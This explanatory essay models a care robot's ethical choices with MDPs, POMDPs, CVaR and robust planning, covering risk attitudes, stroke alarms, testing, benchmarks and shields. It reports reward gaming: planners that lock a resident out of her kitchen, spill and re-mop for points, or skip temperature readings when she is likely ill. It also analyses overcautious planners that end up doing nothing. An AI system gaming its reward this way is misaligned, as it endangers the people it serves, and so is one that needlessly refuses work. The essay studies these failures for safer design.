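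But the choice looks different to someone who designs the system for many accidents. Over 100 independent cases, the cautious rule saves exactly 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma makes the same point about a car that can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such decisions, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. Staying in lane to avoid the risk of two deaths is therefore hard to defend as a rule for all cars, even if it seems prudent for one.

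Thoma asks whether the robot acts for its user or for the people who control many robots, such as manufacturers and regulators. A robot acting for its user should perhaps share her attitude to risk, and might have a setting for it. If the designer doesn't know her attitude, one principle is to use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A robot acting for a manufacturer or regulator should maximise the average outcome, because that almost certainly leads to fewer deaths overall. Thoma thinks both answers have serious drawbacks. Caution on behalf of each user can lead to more deaths in total, while maximising the average imposes choices on users that they would have been entitled to make differently.

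If the resident is the only person who could fall, she has a strong claim to decide how cautious the mopping robot should be. A hospital robot that serves many patients has less reason to depart from the average, because a cautious choice for one patient can leave others worse off.

The argument from large numbers also depends on the cases being independent and the probabilities being right. If 100,000 robots use the same figure for the chance of a fall and that figure is too low, they all underestimate the risk, and this shared error doesn't even out over many homes the way bad luck tends to.

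### Acting on a possible stroke

So far the robot has known whether the resident is standing, on the floor or out of the room. Cloos points out that a real home is only partly observable, because the robot's sensors can't detect everything that matters to a choice. A *partially observable MDP* (POMDP) adds observations to the model, such as an alarm from a wearable sensor, and the probability $O(z \mid s)$ of each observation $z$ in each state $s$. The robot doesn't see the state. It keeps a *belief* $b$, a probability for every possible state, and its policy gives an action for each belief. After taking action $a$ and observing $z$, it updates the belief using Bayes' rule:

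$$b'(s') = \frac{O(z \mid s')\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(z \mid s'')\sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}$$

The sum predicts the next state from the old belief, and $O(z \mid s')$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely.

Suppose the resident has seemed unsteady, which for someone like her means a 0.01 chance that she is having a stroke. The alarm goes off in 90% of strokes, and in 5% of cases where there is no stroke. If it goes off now, and we ignore any change in her condition during the reading, the robot's belief that she is having a stroke becomes

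$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.154$$

The alarm is still more likely to be false than true. In 10,000 such cases, it would go off for 90 of the 100 strokes, but also 495 times when there was no stroke.

Whether the robot should call for help depends on what each mistake costs. Let a treated stroke score -240, an ignored one -600 and a needless call -20. With a belief $b$ in a stroke, calling is better when

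$$-240b - 20(1-b) > -600b, \qquad b > \frac{20}{380} \approx 0.053$$

At a belief of 0.154, calling scores about -54 and doing nothing scores about -92, so the robot should call even though she is probably fine. If the alarm stays silent, the belief falls to about 0.001 and the robot should not call.

The right response to an alarm therefore depends on what the robot believed beforehand. If the robot checked her every twenty minutes, day and night, the sensor would give three or four false alarms a day. Each check would start from the 4 in 10 million chance of a stroke worked out earlier, and an alarm would raise that only to about 7 in a million. A robot that had learned to call an ambulance after every alarm, because that was right when she was unsteady, would call one three or four times a day.

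### False alarms, questions and privacy

A false alarm does more harm if it follows others. The neighbours may stop coming, or the resident may switch the robot off, and then nobody will respond to a real stroke. A fixed penalty of 20 points doesn't include this added harm. If the penalty for a needless call is $F$ points, the robot should call only when its belief that the resident is having a stroke exceeds $F/(360 + F)$, so a single alarm no longer justifies a call once $F$ is above about 65. The designer could record recent false alarms in the state so that the planner accounts for their effect on later calls.

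The robot could also wait for another reading. If the two readings are independent, a second alarm raises the estimated probability of a stroke from 0.154 to about 0.77. But a loose sensor can cause both alarms. The second then adds almost no evidence, and a model that treats the readings as independent will estimate far too high a probability. Waiting also delays treatment if the stroke is real.

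Asking her first is often better than either. In a possible heart attack, Cloos would have the robot ask about crushing chest pain and look for pale skin and heavy sweating. Suppose a question and a look at her face give a worrying result in 80% of strokes and in 10% of cases without a stroke. After the alarm, a worrying result raises the robot's belief that she is having a stroke to 0.59, and a reassuring one lowers it to 0.039, just below the threshold for calling. If asking takes 2 points off the score, then asking and calling only after a worrying result scores about -52, slightly better than the -54 for calling immediately.

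The small advantage of asking first comes with a large change in who bears the risk. Asking prevents 90% of the needless calls that follow an alarm, but it also makes the robot ignore one in five of the strokes the alarm detected. As Cloos notes, people explain away their symptoms until the damage is serious, and many have strokes in their sleep. So "I'm fine" is weak evidence that she is well, and silence may be a symptom. If the delay makes a treated stroke even 18 points worse, calling immediately is better. The designer could also let the robot call at once and ask her while the phone is ringing, an action the model lacks.

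*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines a general version of this problem: how little information is enough for a reasonably informed ethical decision. Within one model, a POMDP gives the answer that the robot should stop investigating when the next observation would take more points off its score than better decisions would add. In the stroke example, the alarm raises the expected score from -6 to -3.75, so it is worth 2.25 points each time the person seems unsteady.

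But the planner accounts only for the penalties that the designer has included. If watching the resident has no penalty, more observation can never make the plan worse, so the planner will tend to favor a camera in the bathroom. Cloos suggests a wearable unit that transmits her heart signal, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. This could save her life, but it also produces a continuous medical record that insurers or relatives might like to see. A penalty for observation would still let the planner trade her privacy for other goals. Letting her refuse particular sensors seems better, though the robot would then have to act on a less certain belief.

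The hidden state can be something other than her health. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016) uses a POMDP to model moral uncertainty, as in the "Cake or Death" problem, where the agent can ask what is right before acting. If the robot asks whether she wants an ambulance, her answer is evidence about both her condition and her wishes, so the robot should not treat a clear refusal only as a sign that she feels well.

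### Moral constraints when the robot can't see the state

A rule such as "never ignore a stroke" is simple when the robot knows what is happening. In a POMDP, the robot is almost never certain that there is no stroke, so a rule that forbids any chance of ignoring one would make it call for help all the time. The constraint therefore has to apply to the robot's belief or to the expected number of mistakes.

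Researchers have extended several of the methods for MDPs in this way, including limits on expected harm and rankings of goals with slack. But adding a constraint doesn't give the robot information it lacks. If the robot calls after every alarm, it misses a stroke in 1 of every 1,000 cases where she seems unsteady. To halve that rate with the same sensor, it would also have to call in a randomly chosen half of the cases where the alarm is silent. A designer who wants fewer missed strokes would do better to improve the sensor or have the robot ask a question.

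Pariente and Indelman (2026) warn in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* that averaging over a belief can hide a dangerous state. They replace the average cost of each action with its CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the states the robot might be in. The rest of the problem keeps its usual form, and existing planners can solve it. Their bound on the error from approximating beliefs grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If a planner instead applies CVaR to future beliefs at every step, the corresponding factor is multiplied by $1/\alpha$ each time, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten steps left it is ten billion instead of ten.

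In the stroke example, this method lowers the threshold for calling from 0.053 to $0.053\alpha$, as long as the believed probability of a stroke is no higher than $\alpha$. If the robot considers only the worst tenth of its belief ($\alpha = 0.1$), it calls as soon as the resident seems unsteady, without waiting for the alarm. It would then catch nearly every stroke but make 99 needless calls for each real one. The method makes sense if a needless call does little harm, but much less sense if repeated calls lead people to ignore the robot.

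A POMDP is also much harder to solve than an MDP, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Pariente and Indelman approximate a belief by a weighted sample of possible states. That sample can leave out the state in which the person is having a stroke, just as sampled outcomes can leave out a fall. CVaR doesn't help then, because it is calculated from a sample that contains no bad state.

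### Planning with a range of probabilities

The chance of a fall after asking is 0.002 in the example because we invented it. A real designer would have an estimate and some idea of how wrong it could be. A *robust MDP* replaces each list of transition probabilities with a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of lists that the designer considers possible. The planner then chooses the action with the best result under the worst probabilities in the set:

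$$V(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\; \sum_{s'} P(s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Here $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward when the step ends in $s'$. The planner can still work step by step if choosing the worst probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for another.

Suppose the chance of a fall could be as high as 0.04 when the robot mops now and 0.03 when it asks first. If a fall is still worth -240, the worst-case values are:

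$$\text{mop now: } 0.96 \times 10 - 0.04 \times 240 = 0$$

$$\text{ask, then mop: } -2 + 0.97 \times 10 - 0.03 \times 240 = 0.5$$

Leaving the floor dirty is worth 0 and asking is worth slightly more, so the robot still asks. If the upper limit after asking were above 0.032, it would leave the floor dirty.

The result is close because the designer was far less sure about asking than about mopping now. The upper limit on the chance of a fall is twice the estimate for mopping now and 15 times the estimate for asking. The designer could have a good reason for this, such as a resident who often forgets what she has just said. If both limits were twice their estimates, asking would be worth 7. The width of the range can matter more than the estimate, so it needs evidence too. To be 95% confident that the chance of a fall after asking is below 0.032, someone would have to watch about 93 moppings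 after asking and see no falls.

Robust planning is closely related to CVaR. Majumdar and Pavone explain that CVaR, like many other risk measures, equals a worst-case average over a set of probability distributions. Godbout and Durand describe CVaR's set as every distribution that multiplies any outcome's probability by at most $1/\alpha$. Counting only the worst sixteenth of evenings therefore lets the chance of a fall rise from 0.002 to 0.032, the value at which the robot stopped mopping in both calculations.

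The two methods still have different uses. CVaR suits a designer who trusts the model's probabilities but wants to guard against bad luck, whereas a robust MDP is meant for cases where the probabilities themselves are in doubt. CVaR also can't account for a harm that the model omits, because it only rescales the model's probabilities. The model gives slipping on a dirty floor a probability of zero, and rescaling leaves it at zero for any choice of $\alpha$. A designer can include slipping in a robust MDP, but only after recognizing that it could happen.

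### When caution leads to doing nothing

Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car designed never to crash would never leave the garage. A robust planner can similarly end up doing nothing when the designer adds several precautions, each reasonable on its own. Suppose the designer also decides that the chance of dying after a fall could be 0.10 instead of 0.05, even if the robot calls at once. "Fallen" is then worth -280, and asking before mopping is worth -0.7 in the worst case. The robot leaves the floor dirty because the planner uses the upper limits of both probabilities together, though this combination may be much less likely than either one alone.

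A designer can reduce this effect by ruling out implausible combinations, but that makes the computation harder because the planner can no longer treat each state separately. Another approach is to minimise the largest *regret*, the amount by which an action could fall short of the best one for the true probabilities. Suppose the chance of a fall is between 0.02 and 0.04 if the robot mops now and between 0.002 and 0.033 if it asks, with a fall again worth -240. Worst-case planning leaves the floor dirty. But leaving it could be up to 7.5 points worse than the best choice, while asking could be at most 5.25 points worse, so a robot that minimised regret would ask. The drawback is that regret measures a missed chance to clean the floor in the same units as a fall the robot caused, which someone who wants special protection against falls may not accept.

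Planning for the worst case is also biased if the designer is pessimistic only about the robot's actions. In the calculation that gave asking a value of -0.7, leaving the floor unmopped was the best choice because its value was fixed at 0. If grease on the floor could cause a fall with a probability of 0.003, leaving it would be worth -0.84, which is below the value of asking, so the robot should ask and mop. The resident might also get tired of the dirt and mop the floor herself, which could easily be more dangerous than letting the robot do it. The robot would then have no mopping accidents on its record, but the resident would be no safer.

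In the stroke example, doing nothing is the more dangerous choice. If the chance of a stroke when the resident seems unsteady is probably 0.01 but could be 0.06, a robust planner calls before the alarm sounds, because 0.06 is above the threshold of 0.053. Cloos wants the Utilibot never to miss a chance to save a life by failing to act, and assuming the worst about her health helps with that. But it also leads to more needless calls, each of which could keep an ambulance from someone else. The model includes only one resident, so its worst case doesn't count harm to that other person.

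## Testing the plan before and during use

However cautious a planner is, it can't protect anyone from a harm that its model leaves out. Someone other than the designer should therefore test the finished plan before the robot enters a home, and keep checking it afterwards. An inspector who has to approve the mopping robot could use this procedure:

| Step | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Let the planner use every action the robot is physically capable of | The best plan gets a high score in a way the resident would object to |
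| 2. Walk through the house and list what the robot can touch, wet, move or block | Something on the list has no variable in the model, or no reward |
| 3. Calculate the chance of each harm under the finished plan | A harm exceeds its limit, or no state represents it |
| 4. Run trials | Harm occurs more often than calculated, or there are too few runs to tell |
| 5. Stage an accident and ask for an explanation | Nobody can reconstruct what the robot estimated or which alternatives it rejected |
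| 6. Interfere with the cameras, the phone and the robot's path | The robot carries on, or stops in a way that leaves the resident in danger |
| 7. Compare the model's predictions with events during use | People behave differently from the model and nobody notices |

The exchange-rate tests described earlier should come first because they take only a line of algebra, but they check only the harms the designer remembered to include.

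### Plans that exploit the measure

Suppose the robot can lock the kitchen door, mop, and unlock the door once the floor is dry. Because nobody can slip, this plan is worth 10 points, compared with 7.5 for asking first, so the planner will always lock the resident out of her kitchen.

Limiting falls or ranking safety above cleaning doesn't stop the robot from locking her out, because the model has no term for her freedom to use the kitchen. Before the robot could lock the door, a limit of zero falls kept it from mopping at all. Now it can lock the door, meet the limit and still earn the full 10 points. Ranking safety first gives the same result, because locking the door is at least as good as every other plan for both safety and cleaning. With the original rewards, a penalty of more than 2.5 points for locking her out would make the robot ask instead. Under a limit of zero falls, the penalty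 would have to exceed 10 points, because the only alternative is to leave the floor dirty.

A robot rewarded only for preventing falls could go further and keep her in her chair all day. Its model leaves out her freedom and has no variable for her strength. Sitting all day weakens her legs and makes a fall more likely months later, but a model of a single evening can't represent that effect.

Rewards for good health can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the robot's reward is the score of each temperature reading, with 1,000 for normal, -800 for a high fever and 0 for no reading. If $p$ is the chance that she has a fever, taking her temperature is worth

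$$1000(1-p) - 800p$$

which is negative when $p$ is above 0.56. The robot therefore takes her temperature when she is probably well and avoids taking it when she is probably ill. The designer has attached the reward to the reading instead of to her health. If the score depended on her actual temperature, skipping the reading would gain nothing, and taking it would help whenever the result could lead to better treatment.

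*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. The mopping robot's reward has the same flaw, because it gives 10 points for cleaning a floor and subtracts nothing for dirtying one. The problem does not appear in the model because the model ends after one floor. A robot that worked all day could keep earning points by spilling water and mopping it up. Rewarding each hour that the floor stays clean would remove the incentive.

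If the planner's model includes actions that nobody intends the robot to use, the planner will often find tricks that an inspector would miss. An unexpectedly high score is a warning sign. For example, asking first can never earn more than 8 points, so a plan that scores 10 is worth checking.

### Side effects outside the model

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. The paper describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing the mess around the house. In South Korea, another robot vacuum caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem with hair emerged only after people in Asia started using the robots.

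The vacuum cleaner in Florida kept cleaning, so a record of completed cleaning cycles would not have shown a problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that side effects are harder to identify at design time when they don't stop the robot from finishing its task. A robot can also detect an effect without having any information that it is bad. Its camera might record a scratch it made on the wall, but unless scratches have a penalty, the planner doesn't count another scratch against a plan.

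They give three reasons why a model may lack this information. Designers find side effects hard to foresee, homes differ from the places where the robot is tested, and people differ in what they mind. The inspector's walk through the house helps with the second and third. It might reveal that a grandchild visits on Sundays and crawls on the kitchen floor, or that the resident minds wet footprints on her carpet more than a dirty kitchen.

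### Inverse reward design and later methods

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete statement of it. The designer chose the reward with certain surroundings in mind, so it is good evidence of what she wants there but poor evidence of what she wants elsewhere. The robot works out which rewards she might have meant, a problem they call *inverse reward design*.

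They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she wants in the environment she has in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the list of weights she wrote, $w^*$ is the list that would express what she wants, and $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she had in mind. The term $\phi(\xi)$ gives the features of a run $\xi$, such as the number of clean floors and falls, and $\beta$ represents how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$.

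Suppose the designer tested the mopping reward only in homes without small children. In those homes, a penalty of 1,000 for a child crawling through cleaning fluid would have led to the same behaviour as no penalty. The reward she wrote is therefore not evidence that she is indifferent to this happening, and when the grandchild visits, the robot should consider both that she minds and that she doesn't. Averaging over these possibilities would mean planning with one average penalty, which ignores the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, so the robot would wait until the child had gone.

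They tested this on a simulated grid. The designer's reward covered dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps also contained lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even without a lava detector. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three known types. The literal robot was misled when the classifier labelled lava as the target. The robot using inverse reward design found it harder to infer what the designer wanted from terrain that was already sorted.

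The main drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like, such as a pot of gold. The method also has to solve planning problems while inferring the reward, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried it only in simple environments with rewards that are weighted sums. A year later, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) addressed part of the problem by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combining them. This reduced the designer's work and improved the results.

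Later work relied more on asking people. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method that keeps the original task reward and adds a penalty for side effects, which it learns from feedback. The method puts the task first and reduces side effects only within a set slack, the amount of task reward the robot may give up. They therefore advise against using it where safety is critical.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose which situations to ask about and what kind of answer to request. It might ask someone to approve an action, correct it or demonstrate a better one. In four simulated tasks, the method caused about as much harm as the alternatives, or less. But compared with a robot that ignored side effects, the average journey cost was 36% higher in a navigation task and 75% higher in a task with breakable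 vases. Anand and Saisubramanian describe the effect on performance as not substantial, which seems to understate these increases.

They also assume that feedback is immediate and accurate, and define side effects as immediate consequences of an action. A slip ten minutes after mopping falls outside that definition, and someone who watched the robot mop an empty kitchen would probably approve of the action.

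### Calculating the chance of each harm

Once the plan is fixed, the robot has no choices left to make, and the inspector can calculate how likely it is to reach any given state. Let $x(s)$ be the chance of eventually reaching "dead" from state $s$. It is 1 in "dead", 0 in the other end states, and elsewhere

$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, x(s')$$

For the robot that asks first and calls at once, this gives the same 1 in 10,000 chance of death as before. A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM, solves these equations for much larger models. It can also check requirements about the order of events, such as the limit given earlier on the chance of a fall before the robot finishes.

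The inspector should convert the results into periods that mean something to the resident. A 0.002 chance of a fall sounds small, but if the robot mops once a week, the chance of at least one fall in a year is

$$1 - 0.998^{52} \approx 0.10$$

Over ten years it is about 65%. She might accept the first figure and refuse the second.

### How many trials a rare harm needs

If a model is too large to solve exactly, the inspector can simulate the plan many times and count the harms. Seeing none is reassuring only after enough runs. If the true risk is $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, we need

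$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

or about 3,000 runs without a single event. The number is roughly 3 divided by the risk, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. If one harm occurs, the inspector needs about 4,700 runs to support the same claim about 1 in 1,000.

A simulator that uses the model's own probabilities will only reproduce the answer that the equations already give. Three thousand simulated moppings can't show that the chance of a fall is really 0.01 instead of 0.002. The inspector needs evidence from outside the model to find that error.

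Real trials are slow and can hurt people. At one mopping a week, 3,000 moppings would take 100 homes about seven months. Given the example's probabilities, the robot would cause about six falls, with a 26% chance of at least one death. The robot would also almost certainly fail the test, because its true chance of causing a fall is twice the limit.

Testing the steps separately is safer. With the floor dry, the inspector can count how often people enter after saying they won't, and can use a dummy to test the robot's response to a fall. If people enter in 6 of 300 trials, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 4%. If 1 in 10 people who enter would slip, the chance of a fall is then below about 0.4%. This assumes that people who forget what they told the robot are no more likely to slip than anyone else, which may be false for someone who is ill or confused.

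The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Three thousand runs in one kitchen with one healthy volunteer are weak evidence of how safely the robot will act around a frail resident on old tiles, and a software update that changes the plan can make earlier trials irrelevant.

### Explaining the plan to someone it has hurt

Suppose the resident says she is staying in the living room, changes her mind, and slips. She asks why the robot mopped. The values show that asking and mopping scored highest, at 7.5. If the designer has stored the parts separately, they also show how the 7.5 arose:

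$$9.98 \text{ (clean floor)} - 2 \text{ (question)} - 0.48 \text{ (possible fall)} = 7.5$$

She can learn from this that the robot took her safety into account, estimated the chance of a fall at 1 in 500, and would have left the floor alone only if a fall had counted almost 17 times as heavily as it did. She may well object that nobody asked her whether a clean floor was worth that risk. The numbers accurately explain the choice but can't justify the weights behind it.

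They also don't show whether she was unlucky or the estimate was wrong. To find out, investigators need a record of what the robot detected, which version of the plan it used and where its probabilities came from. Baum and colleagues make a similar point about accountability, citing the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which even experts struggled to tell what the software was doing. They argue that a robot with incomplete information needs both moral constraints and the ability to explain its decisions before people have good reason to trust it.

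*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that explains plans using one of three ethical principles. The deontological principle rules out plans that contain an inherently bad action. The utilitarian principle requires a plan to reach the best final state the robot can achieve. The do-no-harm principle rules out plans that cause a bad fact in the final state. A user can ask why the plan includes one action rather than another, and the system then makes a new plan with the user's alternative and compares the moral reasons for the two plans.

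To test the explanations, Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people online. They analysed the answers of 245, leaving out anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30. Each participant read a robot's judgement of the trolley problem with an explanation based on one of the principles. They then predicted the robot's judgement of a different case, in which a man could stop the trolley only by pushing someone off a bridge.

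The predictions differed strongly depending on the principle in the explanation ($F(6, 944) = 33.452$, $p < 0.0001$). People who read the utilitarian explanation were more likely to expect the robot to approve of pushing. Explanations that also discussed the alternative action seemed to have a somewhat larger effect, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

This is decent evidence that people can apply a principle from one case to another. It doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because every participant received one. The deontological explanation said only that pulling a lever isn't inherently bad, so participants had to decide for themselves that pushing someone is. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few principles and one simple dilemma.

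The results of their plans are also certain, whereas those of the mopping robot's plan aren't. Judged by what actually happened, the same decision would violate the do-no-harm principle on the one evening in 500 when she slips and satisfy it on the other 499. An explanation based on an agreed limit would suit her case better. It could include the estimated chance of a fall (0.002), the highest chance she had accepted (0.005), and the fact that the robot had asked her first. She could then dispute the estimate or change the limit.

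### Where MDPs fit in robots with learned models

The mopping robot has a table of probabilities that an inspector can read. Some of the most capable new robots instead rely on a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, pairs one with a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. According to Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*, the reasoning model plans tasks with several steps and changes course when a step fails. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) describes it as a vision-language model that outputs text. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer vision-language-action model.

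These robots plan, but a planner that outputs text doesn't need anyone to write down transition probabilities or a penalty for a fall, so an inspector has no table to correct and no exchange rate to calculate. MDPs still matter as theory. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* explains that a program can use reinforcement learning instead of planning when the probabilities or rewards are unknown, and that all reinforcement learning builds on MDPs. But not all training is reinforcement learning. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Google trained its model for each demonstrated task with a mixture of human remote control, video examples and simulation.

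An explicit MDP could still choose whether to mop, ask or leave the floor, while the learned model carried out the movements. This is a possible design, not a description of Google DeepMind's robots. The MDP would need realistic success rates for each action. Dutchcowboys reports that Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The mopping example assumes that calling for help always works. If one call in ten failed, and a failed call were as dangerous as finishing the floor first, the chance of dying after a fall would rise from 0.05 to 0.065.

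### What safety benchmarks measure

Developers of these robots often test *semantic safety*, meaning common-sense knowledge of what is dangerous. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark includes questions based on hospital injury reports and scores a model by how often it agrees with human judgements of safety. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), random answers scored 49.2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6% with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as its instructions, and 94.67% with the best generated set of rules.

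Even with those rules, the model disagreed with people on about one question in 19. This isn't an estimate of how often it would cause an accident, because the questions focus on dangerous situations, which may be rare in a given home, and a robot can give the right answer and then do the wrong thing. Mopping an empty kitchen also doesn't look dangerous in a photograph. The MDP calculation estimates how often the robot's plan creates a hazard, which a benchmark of whether it recognises hazards doesn't measure.

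The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, fills more of this gap. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues added video and questions about the limits of particular robots, such as whether a box is too heavy to lift. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, they found that models understood danger better in text than in video, that none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body, and that the smaller models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud.

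A later benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when uncertain. *ARC* calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because the benchmark doesn't certify the whole system or settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. MoralityGym has the same limits.

Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, relaying a report by Metro, describes tests by Robocurve in which physical robots exceeded the accepted risk threshold 27% of the time. The figure rose to 88% when researchers blurred the camera images. In one test, they put a baby doll beside a baguette and told the robot to stab the object that wasn't the bread. The article doesn't give the number of tests or define the threshold, so the percentages are hard to interpret, but an inspector should still repeat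 the tests with blurred camera images.

### Blocking actions while the robot works

A *shield* checks each action just before the robot takes it and blocks those that are too dangerous. This can protect people even when the robot's main controller is a learned model that nobody can inspect. Svegliato and colleagues criticise the ethical governor for considering only the immediate reaction, but a shield can use an MDP to look further ahead. For each action, it calculates the chance of death if the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

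$$h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} h(s',a')$$

with a value of 1 for "dead" and 0 for the other end states. In "dirty floor", this gives 0.001 for mopping at once, 0.0001 for asking first and 0 for leaving the floor. A threshold of 0.0005 would block only the first.

The same threshold would block every action in "fallen", because even calling for help immediately leaves a 0.05 chance of death. So the shield needs a second rule that always permits the safest available action, which here is calling immediately. Small permitted risks also add up. A robot that took a 0.0004 risk every evening would never trigger the shield, but over a year it would have about a 14% chance of killing someone.

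Google DeepMind also uses several layers of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes reasoning about safety before acting and using lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. According to Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities*, Gemini Robotics ER 2 can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone gets too close.

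Stopping the robot helps if the danger is its arm, but a wet floor stays dangerous, and a stopped robot may be unable to block the doorway or dry the floor in time. An inspector should therefore interrupt the robot halfway through each task and check whether the resident is safe when it stops. A shield can also fail along with the planner if both rely on the same camera, so it should have its own sensors where possible.

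### What a proof about the model covers

A model checker can prove that the mopping robot's chance of killing someone is 0.0001 each time it mops. The proof covers every sequence of events in the model, including ones too rare to appear in trials. It applies to the real kitchen only if the model's probabilities are right, the robot correctly identifies the state, and its body and software carry out the plan.

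Suppose the robot fails to notice one fall in four, and an unnoticed fall is as dangerous as a delayed call. The chance of death becomes

$$0.002 \times (0.75 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.20) = 0.000175$$

which is 75% higher than the proven figure. There is no mistake in the proof, since the model assumes that the robot notices every fall. A proof for a robust MDP would cover a range of probabilities, and a POMDP could include missed falls, but neither would cover a grandchild who isn't in the model.

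The inspector should therefore list the proof's assumptions so that they can be monitored. The model predicts that the resident will enter the wet kitchen once in every 50 moppings after saying she won't. If she enters five times in the first 50, the prediction is probably wrong, because five or more entries would happen only about 3 times in 1,000 if it were right. At that rate, and with a 1 in 10 chance of slipping each time she enters, her chance of a fall is about 0.01 per mopping, twice the limit she accepted. Even if she hasn't fallen, the robot should stop mopping while she is awake until someone has corrected the model.
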